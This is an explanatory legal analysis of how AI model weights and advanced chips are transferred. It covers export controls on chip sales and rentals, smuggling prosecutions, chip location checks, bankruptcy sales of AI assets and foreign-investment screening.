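Northgate used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model and had $700 million in revenue last year. It sells the weights to Calder, a software company with $3 billion in revenue. Calder promises not to use the weights for cyberattacks, to keep Northgate's safety tests, and to give Northgate the first chance to buy the weights back. Two years later, Calder sells a copy of the weights to a third company, Dunmore, without telling Dunmore about the promises or Northgate about the sale.

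Northgate can sue Calder for breaking the right of first refusal, but it may struggle to prove a financial loss. If Dunmore drops the safety tests, it would mostly put strangers at risk. Northgate has no contract with Dunmore and no longer owns the trade secret. It might have a claim against Dunmore for interfering with its contract with Calder, but only if Dunmore knew about the promises when it bought.

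Northgate could have required Calder to make any later buyer sign the same promises directly with Northgate. That would protect Northgate until somebody in the chain sold without getting those promises from the buyer, and then its claim would be mainly against that seller. A non-transferable licence would have been safer, because Calder would have had nothing to sell and Northgate could have sued Dunmore for misusing its secret as soon as Dunmore knew, or should have known, where the weights came from.

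The statutes fill only part of the gap. If the model runs in New York, Northgate has to renew its disclosure statement when it sells to Calder. If Calder then fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations, it uses a third of one percent of the original computing, far below the EU's one-third threshold. Calder would then be a frontier developer in New York only on the broad reading. If Dunmore runs the model unchanged, it may not have to file anything in New York, whatever its revenue.

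A customer whom the model harmed before the first sale would normally have to sue Northgate. If Northgate has paid the sale price to its shareholders and dissolved, the customer can try to recover some of that money from the shareholders or argue that Calder falls within one of the exceptions. Calder would have a weaker defense if it kept Northgate's name, staff and customers than if it took only a file.

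## Export rules that follow chips from owner to owner

A chip maker generally can't enforce its conditions of sale against second-hand buyers, but the US government can enforce export controls against them. Those controls apply to the chip itself, so a company that buys one third-hand in Singapore may need a US export licence to sell it, even if nobody in the deal is American. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is a government permit, separate from the licence a developer grants to use its model.

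### When a chip needs permission to move

The regulations cover goods from the United States, as BIS explains. They also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and some foreign goods that depend on American technology. Nvidia's most advanced chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan that use such technology. One of those chips remains subject to the rules even when it is built into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

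Three kinds of event can require an export licence:

- An **export** sends the chip out of the United States.
- A **re-export** sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the chip's end user or end use within one foreign country, as defined in BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016). The chip doesn't have to move.

Many of these events need no licence. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 advanced chips needed a licence mainly if they were going to one of about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A new rule then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

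Suppose an American dealer has an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, in December 2026.

| What happens to the chip | Legal event | Export licence |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer sells it to a data centre in Texas | None | Not needed |
| The data centre sells it to a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Malaysia | Export | Needed |
| The cloud company sells it to another Malaysian-owned company nearby | In-country transfer | Needed |
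| That company sells it to a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan | Re-export | Normally not needed |
| The data centre rents it to a Japanese company | Normally none | Not needed |
| The data centre starts renting it, with thousands of others, to a Chinese company | In-country transfer, because the end use has changed | Needed |
| The data centre sells it to a company in Shanghai | Re-export | Needed |

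If the Malaysian buyers had American parent companies, their purchases wouldn't need licences under the new country rule, but the suppliers would have to report the purchases to BIS every month. Under the same rule, a lender that repossessed chips in Malaysia would generally need an export licence to hand them to a new local tenant.

The sale to Shanghai would be especially difficult. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, under certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American users. These conditions were written for new exports, so a seller in Japan would have difficulty meeting them with a used chip.

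BIS has also dropped a control, which it never enforced, on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Export law therefore follows chips more closely than weights, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Looking through to the owners

A Chinese company could try to avoid the rules by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The headquarters test stops this because it depends on where the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered.

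A takeover after the chips arrive is harder to classify. If a Chinese company bought all the shares of the Japanese data centre's owner, the H200 would stay in place and the same company would still use it, so the share sale might not count as an in-country transfer. But any further advanced chips would need an export licence. The data centre might also need one to use its existing chips for its new parent.

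Exporters need a licence to send many American goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The list traditionally didn't cover a named company's legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. BIS worried that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by creating new subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS (2025) therefore published the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. It also covers companies owned by certain military users and sanctioned people.

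BIS adds together the stakes held by companies on the Entity List. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that if two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a Singapore cloud company, the cloud company is covered. For advanced chips, the rule would add most to the headquarters test in cases like this, because neither listed company has to be the cloud company's parent.

The 50% rule is based on ownership rather than control. A listed company that owned 20% of a foreign chip buyer but appointed its whole board wouldn't automatically bring the buyer under the rule. A listed owner could also remove a buyer from the rule by cutting its stake from 50% to 49%, even if it kept its board seats. The rule doesn't cover American companies, whoever owns them.

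The rule isn't in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, without changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The new date matches the latest extension of the truce, so the rule's return probably depends more on trade talks than on how well it would work.

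### Renting chips a company can't buy

For several years, renting the best American chips abroad seemed to be the easiest lawful way for a Chinese company to use them. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity wasn't exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, and their data centres sold computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

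BIS published a rule against this on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs an export licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit applies to the combined total for all such customers, and data centres that work as a single system count as one.

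A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system are also enough.

BIS also says that a rule from October 2023 already covered some rentals. That rule restricts chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese customer that uses more than half of a data centre's compute, even remotely, and has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

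The two tests catch different deals. A data centre in Japan with 1,000 H100s might rent 600 to a Chinese company. That is about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new limit, but it's 60% of the data centre's compute. A data centre with 100,000 H100s might rent the same company 5,000. That is only 5% of its compute, but it's about 79 million TPP, which is over the limit.

The licence requirement also applies to a data centre that already has its chips, even if it had no part in importing them. If it starts providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of compute, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get an export licence if they want to continue. Compute used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the supplier reports it.

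A chip seller must also obtain information about how a data centre it supplies screens its clients, including whether people or companies in embargoed countries own or control those clients. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. Unlike the 50% rule, this check covers control as well as ownership.

A Chinese company can still rent chips located in the United States without triggering the new rule, because those chips have never been exported. The rule does cover American-run data centres abroad, so it gives American cloud companies a reason to serve Chinese customers from the United States, where American authorities can at least inspect the data centres.

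BIS may not have the power to regulate compute rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS control foreigners' access to restricted technology over the internet. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026 and will lapse unless it is enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

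BIS has a better argument for controlling the chips than for controlling the service. It can argue that a chip exported for one use needs permission to be used for another, which is close to how in-country transfers have always worked. The argument is weaker when a data centre keeps the same chips and does the same kind of work for different clients.

### Chips in the Gulf

Agreements let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) receive very large numbers of American chips while the US government decides who there may use them. The main local partner is G42, a state-backed AI company whose investors include Microsoft. Under a plan announced in May 2025, G42 is to build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. G42's cloud division, Core42, runs chips itself, and Microsoft has its own data centres in the country.

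In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

BIS went further for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists organisations that can receive advanced chips there without an export licence. They are UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The list also covers the American companies' subsidiaries. State-owned companies don't qualify as government agencies, so they need their own approval.

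The final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list, but the purchaser need not be, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. An SPV could therefore buy chips with bank loans and lease them to G42 without being on the list itself. If G42 stopped paying, however, the SPV couldn't simply lease the same chips to an unlisted Emirati company.

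G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the two companies must become "U.S. companies" or apply for renewed approval. The rule doesn't define that term. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export specialists said they had never seen such a requirement and didn't know how to meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American owner. It has reportedly held exploratory talks about such a sale. Another possibility is to put the most sensitive business under a separate, American-controlled board.

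The rule also has no clause about what happens if G42 is sold, so the result would depend on the buyer:

- If Microsoft bought all of G42, G42 would become the subsidiary of an approved American company and should keep its access to chips.
- If a Chinese company bought it, the headquarters test would override G42's place on the list, and new chips would need an export licence. The rule wouldn't automatically return the chips it already had.
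- If a French company bought it, G42's approval would apparently continue until April 2027, but BIS could end it sooner by giving notice.

An asset sale would be simpler to control. If G42 sold its chips to an unlisted company in the UAE, the sale would be an in-country transfer and would need an export licence.

An approval with a short expiry date gives the US government more influence than a permanent one with a change-of-control clause. G42 needs new chips every year or two to stay competitive, so BIS can review its owners each time it applies, without proving that anyone has broken a rule. But G42's customers and lenders can't know in 2026 whether the company will be able to buy chips in 2028.

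### What the smuggling cases show

Smugglers rely more on false paperwork than on hidden cargo. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over a scheme that used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which didn't sell any property. Prosecutors said the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China in two shipments, and that investigators stopped two more shipments containing 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s.

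A larger case became public the next month. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips if each cost about $30,000. Others in the network were accused of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

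In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the conspirators set out dummy machines to fool inspectors. If that is true, even warehouse visits did not reveal that the real servers were gone. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, has also faced allegations of diverting chips to China, according to National Law Review.

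Someone convicted of an export violation can go to prison for up to 20 years and must forfeit their interest in the goods. Forfeiture works if agents reach the chips before the chips leave the country. Once a chip is in China, an American court can punish the seller but can't easily get the chip back. Prosecutions are a poor measure of how many chips get through, because they include only the schemes investigators discovered.

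### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be or that someone had tampered with it.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
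2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Slow networks make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has stolen its key.

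A location check would have made the dummy servers useless, because an empty case can't produce the right signature. It could also help honest buyers, since a government might allow more sales if it could check where chips were. A registry of serial numbers records where each chip should be, and a location check could test that record cheaply, without sending an inspector.

Nvidia has resisted mandatory controls inside its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack important computers. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Foreign buyers also worry that Washington could use mandatory controls against them in a trade dispute. Buyers who distrust American chips might choose Chinese ones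 instead.

Those objections are strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a location check, which needn't let anyone stop the chip. Nvidia itself said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were. But an optional check is of little use against smugglers, who can decline to install it. If someone disconnected a chip from the internet, even a compulsory check would show only that the chip had stopped responding.

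Location checks also can't detect a forbidden rental. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Japan, the checks will correctly show that the chips are in Japan. BIS has to rely on the data centre's records of its clients and their owners, and data centres may be reluctant to share those records with chip sellers that run their own cloud businesses.

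## What happens to models and chips when their owner goes bankrupt

When the owner of a chip or model goes bankrupt, a court supervises the choice of buyer. For chips, export rules limit which buyers are eligible.

No frontier AI developer has been through bankruptcy, so the nearest examples are smaller companies. The DNA-testing company 23andMe sold its business in 2025, including data on about 13 million customers. Builder.ai, a London start-up once worth about $1.5 billion, collapsed the same year. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the Builder.ai case settled little about AI assets because it centred on alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's technology. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but it is also an imperfect guide because it had already moved away from building its own language models, as Futurism reported.

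### What enters the estate

Suppose Northgate runs out of cash and files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or finds a buyer. Section 541 puts nearly all of Northgate's property and contract rights into a pool called the estate. Bankruptcy doesn't enlarge those rights, so if Northgate only had permission to use something, the estate has only that permission.

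| Part | Inside Northgate's estate | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Northgate's copies and its trade secret rights | The cloud host's right to use its own copy |
| Data | Data that Northgate owns, and its licences | Publishers' ownership of the data they licensed |
| Chips | The right to use them under the lease | Title, which stays with the SPV |
| Shares | Northgate's shares in any subsidiaries | The trust's special share and the public's shares |
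| Staff | Nothing | The staff, who can resign |

### The automatic stay, and who runs the company

The filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars most creditors from suing, seizing property or ending contracts without the court's permission. Northgate's SPV couldn't take back its chips over missed rent, because the right to use them belongs to the estate. A landlord couldn't evict Northgate from a data centre either. Regulators can still enforce safety and export laws, though they generally can't collect money.

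Lessors still have some protection. Northgate must pay a landlord the rent that falls due after the filing, but it normally doesn't have to keep up payments on leased equipment until 60 days after the filing. If rent on the 100,000 chips is $868 million a year, Northgate could put off paying about $143 million. A lender with a security interest can ask the court to lift the stay if its collateral is losing value and Northgate doesn't compensate it for the loss. That argument is strong for AI chips because they lose value quickly.

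The bankruptcy stay came too late to protect Builder.ai's cash. Viola Credit had lent the company $50 million in October 2024, then took $37 million from its accounts in May 2025, according to Silicon Canals. Builder.ai had $5 million left, which Indian currency controls restricted, and couldn't pay its staff. A bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing, but usually not from a lender that took only its own collateral.

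In Chapter 11, Northgate's board and managers normally keep running the business day to day, but they need the court's approval for a major sale or loan. The trust can usually keep electing directors during the case. The court can appoint a trustee to replace the managers if it finds fraud or gross mismanagement. Builder.ai entered Chapter 7, the procedure for liquidating a company, in which a trustee takes over from the start.

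A lender that finances the bankruptcy can have more influence in practice than the board, because it can demand a quick sale as a condition of the loan. 23andMe paid 14% interest on its bankruptcy loan. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed. Northgate's chip rent alone would be about $72 million a month, so it couldn't wait long for a better buyer.

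### How a section 363 sale works

Section 363 lets a bankrupt company sell assets, or its whole business, before it has settled how to pay its creditors. Character.AI's sale followed the usual steps, which the company set out in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026):

1. **Opening bid.** Disney agreed on 13 October to pay $20 million for a licence. Lawyers call such a bidder a "stalking horse", because its offer sets a minimum for others to beat.
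2. **Notice.** The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, and the company published them.
3. **Objections and bids.** Most objections were due on 18 November, six days before the deadline for bids. Objections to the winner itself could come later.
4. **Auction.** The company held it on 1 December.
5. **Court hearing.** The judge was due to consider the results on 7 and 8 December.

A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the brand, apps and AI models. It bid $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, for a total of more than $32 million. Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology.

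Disney had already hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the price of the licence. States argued that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge let the sale process continue but didn't approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

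A buyer in a section 363 sale generally takes the assets free of the seller's debts and of lenders' claims, which attach to the sale money instead. This protects the buyer more than an ordinary asset sale, where a court might hold it liable for harm the seller caused. The protection doesn't cover the buyer's own later conduct, and it doesn't always bind people who weren't properly notified of the sale. In 2016 an appeals court let drivers sue the new General Motors over ignition defects that the old company had known about but hadn't disclosed to them. People harmed by a chatbot might make the same argument against a buyer if the original developer hid the danger.

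A lender can also bid with the debt it is owed. If it has a valid $500 million claim on Northgate's weights, it can normally bid up to that amount for them without paying cash. A lender that doesn't want to run a model could therefore end up owning one.

### Selling 23andMe's data

23andMe's auction began in May 2025 with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. TTAM, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business, then offered $305 million. 23andMe reopened the bidding, and Regeneron didn't raise its offer. Independent directors, not Wojcicki, chose TTAM.

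Five states still opposed 23andMe's sale at the end, arguing that their genetic privacy laws required each customer to consent separately. The company replied that bankruptcy law overrode those laws. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri rejected the company's argument. A bankrupt company must generally obey the same restrictions on selling property as any other seller, unless those restrictions depend on its insolvency or conflict with a clear aim of bankruptcy law.

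Walsh nevertheless approved the sale because of its structure. 23andMe would move its assets into a new, wholly owned subsidiary and sell that subsidiary's shares to TTAM. He read the state laws as allowing the transfer to the subsidiary without customers' consent, and found that they didn't regulate the sale of its shares. By the same logic, a state law against selling dangerous models to unsuitable buyers would probably bind a bankrupt developer, but the law would need to cover the sale of a subsidiary that held the weights.

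Walsh delayed the closing for 10 days so that the states could seek a longer pause. The delay mattered because once a sale closes, section 363(m) protects a good-faith buyer from having it reversed on appeal. California failed to stop the transfer and dropped its third attempt in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025). In September it was still asking a district court to undo the sale (Geoghegan, *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says*, 2025). If the assets were model weights, even a successful appeal might achieve little, because the buyer would have had months to copy them.

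### Whether a safer buyer can win with a lower bid

Northgate's board chooses the winning bid, and the judge decides whether to approve it. Judges usually defer to the board if it had a sound business reason, gave proper notice and got a fair price. Character.AI's notice allowed it to accept "higher or otherwise better" offers, so the highest bid doesn't automatically win.

Suppose an unknown company bids $1 billion for Northgate's assets. An established developer bids $950 million and promises to keep Northgate's safety tests. The board thinks the first deal has a 10% chance of collapsing, perhaps because the buyer is foreign and needs government approval. If it collapses, the board expects a later sale to bring only $400 million. The first bid is worth $940 million on average (90% of $1 billion plus 10% of $400 million), so the board can defend accepting the lower bid on financial grounds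 alone.

If the safer developer bid only $700 million, creditors would have good reason to object. But if Northgate owed just $600 million, either bid would repay creditors in full, and shareholders would bear the difference between the bids. A public benefit corporation's board would then have a much better argument for putting its purpose ahead of the price.

In *United Healthcare System* (1997), a federal court in New Jersey let a bankrupt charitable hospital consider its mission as well as the price when choosing a buyer. That precedent is less persuasive for a company that exists partly to make a profit.

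In the 23andMe case, the bidder offering the stronger privacy terms also offered the most money, so Judge Walsh didn't have to choose between privacy and price. He counted those terms in the sale's favour but refused to add others that a court-appointed privacy expert had recommended, including a duty to use customers' data only in their best interests. Walsh asked who would decide what that duty required and who could sue to enforce it. The same questions would arise if a judge were asked to impose a general duty of AI safety on Northgate's buyer.

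### What happens to a public purpose or a trust

Scholars disagree about whether a bankrupt benefit corporation's duty to maximize the value of its estate displaces its public purpose. Hampson (2022), in *When Benefit Corporations File For Bankruptcy, Will Anything Be Different?*, argues that it doesn't, because "value" is vague enough to leave room for the purpose and state law should continue to define directors' duties. He accepts that the purpose can't override rules protecting creditors. When he wrote, he had found only one bankruptcy filing by a benefit corporation, and it didn't raise the issue.

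Hampson relies partly on a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to manage its property according to state law. Walsh held that this statute governs running a business, not selling it. If other judges agree, Hampson's argument is weakest when a business is being sold, which is when its mission is most at risk.

A section 363 sale, like any other sale of all Northgate's assets, would leave its public purpose and its trust with a company that held only cash. Courts generally approve these sales without the shareholder vote that Delaware would otherwise require, so a trust's veto over asset sales may not survive bankruptcy.

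Northgate could avoid an asset sale by keeping its business and restructuring its debts under a Chapter 11 plan. But a plan can cancel old shares, including the trust's, and give new ones to creditors. The Code also requires the reorganised company's charter to forbid issuing non-voting shares and to distribute votes appropriately among the share classes. Creditors might argue that a trust with no economic stake shouldn't elect most of the board. The trust's best chance would be to negotiate a new share before creditors voted on the plan.

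Nonprofits get more protection in bankruptcy than for-profit companies. Section 363(d) of the Bankruptcy Code requires a bankrupt nonprofit to follow the state laws that govern transfers of nonprofit property. This rule would apply if the OpenAI Foundation went bankrupt, but not if only OpenAI Group did, because OpenAI Group is a for-profit company.

The most reliable way to preserve safety commitments is to put them in the sale agreement and the court's order. TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's deletion rights permanently and accepted limits on future sales. Smirks and Pangs said it would uphold Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. But states objected that its contract didn't require it to follow the existing privacy policies after closing, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps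 Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* reported that Alaska's acting attorney general was similarly concerned that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on children's use.

### Which contracts a buyer can take over

Under section 365, Northgate can keep contracts on which both sides still have substantial duties, transfer them to a buyer, or reject them. Rejecting a contract counts as a breach. To keep or transfer one, Northgate must make up any missed payments, and whoever will perform the contract must show that they can.

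Many contracts include a clause that ends them if a party goes bankrupt. Section 365(e) generally makes such clauses unenforceable, because otherwise suppliers could abandon a company when it most needed them. Promises to lend money are an exception. If Anthropic went bankrupt, for example, it couldn't use section 365 to make Broadcom keep lending it money for chip leases.

Section 365(f) also overrides most anti-assignment clauses, so a buyer could take over Northgate's chip lease without the SPV's consent. In an ordinary asset sale, the buyer might need that consent.

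Transfers of non-exclusive patent and copyright licences still need the licensor's consent. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company may even keep such a licence for itself:

- **The hypothetical test** forbids it if the law would bar a transfer, even when nobody plans one. Morgan Lewis lists the federal appeals courts for the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits as following this test.
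- **The actual test**, followed in the First and Fifth Circuits, forbids it only if the company really intends to transfer the licence.
- **The *Footstar* test**, from a New York bankruptcy court, lets the company's own managers keep the licence but not a trustee.

If Northgate filed in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, and depended on someone else's licensed software, the licensor could demand a high price for its consent, even if Northgate had no plans to sell. Cloud suppliers could try the same argument where their contracts include software licences. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, points out that a company that only reaches another developer's model through an API has even less to sell.

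### The cloud host's copy

A buyer that wanted Northgate's model to itself might ask Northgate to reject the cloud host's licence, which runs until the end of 2030. Under section 365(n), the host could choose to keep its existing rights for the rest of the term, as long as it kept paying royalties.

This protection applies only to what the Bankruptcy Code calls intellectual property. The definition doesn't mention weights, but it includes trade secrets, so the law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* concludes that a licence to secret weights probably qualifies. If Northgate had let the weights leak, they might no longer be a trade secret, and the host might have to rely instead on *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that rejecting a licence doesn't take back the rights already granted.

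The host could keep running its copy, but Northgate would no longer have to fix or update it. An ordinary API customer would be worse off because it has no copy to run. If Northgate rejected the customer's contract and shut down the servers, the customer would have only an unsecured claim for damages. A customer that depends on one model can negotiate for an escrow agent to hold the weights and release them if the developer fails.

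Baker Donelson says that the host's rights generally survive a section 363 sale too. The host should still object before the deadline. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003), an appeals court held that a tenant that hadn't objected to the owner's bankruptcy sale had lost its right to occupy the property. A New Jersey court ruled more favorably for trademark licensees in *Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014), but a host with thousands of customers shouldn't rely on that ruling.

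### How an SPV keeps chips out of the estate

Northgate's bankruptcy doesn't make its SPV bankrupt. Northgate must keep the chip lease on its existing terms, transfer it or reject it. If Northgate rejects the lease, the SPV gets its chips back and has an unsecured claim for its losses.

A court can combine the two companies' assets and debts, a remedy called substantive consolidation. The Third Circuit made this difficult in *Owens Corning* (2005). Anyone seeking consolidation must show that, before bankruptcy, the companies ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or that their affairs are now so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. The SPV can guard against consolidation by keeping its own financial records, bank account and directors.

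Ownership by outside investors further protects the SPV. In 2009 the shopping-mall owner General Growth put financially healthy SPVs into bankruptcy along with itself. The court allowed this, though it didn't merge the SPVs' assets with General Growth's. Northgate doesn't control its SPV, so it couldn't put the SPV into bankruptcy in the same way.

The more serious risk is that a court treats a long, non-cancellable chip lease as a secured loan. The chips would then belong to Northgate and become part of its bankruptcy estate, and the SPV would be a lender. Suppose Northgate still owed $2.6 billion and the chips were worth $2.0 billion. A Chapter 11 plan could let Northgate keep the chips by paying the SPV $2.0 billion over time with interest, and treat the other $600 million as unsecured debt. Under a true lease, Northgate would have to pay the full rent or give the chips back.

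### When the bankruptcy is abroad

In a British administration, an outside insolvency practitioner takes over from the directors, so a trust that controlled the board would lose most of its influence at once. Builder.ai was based in London but filed for bankruptcy in the United States and didn't appoint British administrators. As a result, about 200 former employees in Britain couldn't claim government redundancy support, according to BusinessCloud (2025).

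The choice of country could matter even more to a company with a licensed copy of the weights, because neither Britain nor Germany has a direct equivalent of section 365(n). When the German chip maker Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, its administrator tried to end patent licences held by Samsung and other companies. In *Jaffé v. Samsung* (2013), an American appeals court upheld section 365(n) protection for their licences to Qimonda's US patents, but the decision didn't cover its patents elsewhere. If a German developer failed, an American cloud host might therefore keep the right to run the developer's model in Virginia but lose it in Frankfurt.

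## Government power to block, undo or force a sale

A government can block a foreign buyer from acquiring an AI developer even after the buyer has agreed a price and won the approval of the developer's trust. Many countries screen foreign investment, which means officials review purchases for national security risks. Some governments can undo a purchase years after it closed, and the US Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok.

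### What counts as foreign control in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters for the business, whether or not the holder uses it. A majority of the votes normally gives that power, but board seats, a contract or a special share can also give it. A foreign holder of a share like the one Anthropic's trust owns might therefore control an AI developer without any claim on its profits.

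In 2018 Congress extended the system to some stakes that fall short of control. As Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains, these are investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. There is no minimum percentage. CFIUS can review such a stake if it gives the investor any of the following:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
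- a seat on the board, an observer's place or the right to nominate someone
- a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting shares.

A 2% stake with a board observer can therefore need more care than a passive 9% stake. It is less obvious which AI developers fall into this group. "Critical technology" mostly means technology under export control, and the Commerce Department has dropped its specific control on advanced model weights. A developer might instead qualify because of its data, for example if it keeps health or financial details on more than a million people.

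Most filings are voluntary. Filing is compulsory for some investments in critical technology, and when an investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government takes at least 25% of one of these sensitive businesses. The parties must then file at least 30 days before closing. If they don't, they can face a fine of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

A full review has up to three stages:

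1. CFIUS reviews the deal for up to 45 days.
2. If it still has concerns, it investigates for up to another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
3. If it refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide.

The full CFIUS process can take 105 days, or 120 with the extension, counted from the day CFIUS accepts the filing. Parties that run out of time often withdraw and file again. They accept the delay because clearance generally protects a deal from being reopened, while CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time.

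### Conditions and orders to sell

CFIUS often clears a deal on conditions. It might require the company to keep its data in the United States, let only approved staff see it, appoint American directors for security matters and pay an outside monitor. These conditions suit risks that come from access to something, such as data, but are less useful if the government distrusts the owner too much to believe its reports.

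The President can prohibit a deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell. To do so, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act to impair national security, and that other laws aren't adequate to deal with the threat. Courts can review the procedure but not those findings. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

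A buyer often sells the acquired company before the President acts. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in stages from 2016 without telling CFIUS, which objected in 2019. Kunlun sold the app the following year for about $608 million. Reuters had reported that engineers in Beijing had access to Grindr users' personal information for a time. The sale ended Kunlun's ownership but couldn't make anyone who had seen that information forget it or delete copies of it.

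### Britain's broader law

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before its stake in a company doing certain AI work in Britain passes 25%, 50% or 75%. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void. Ministers can also call in other deals for review, including those that give only material influence over a company.

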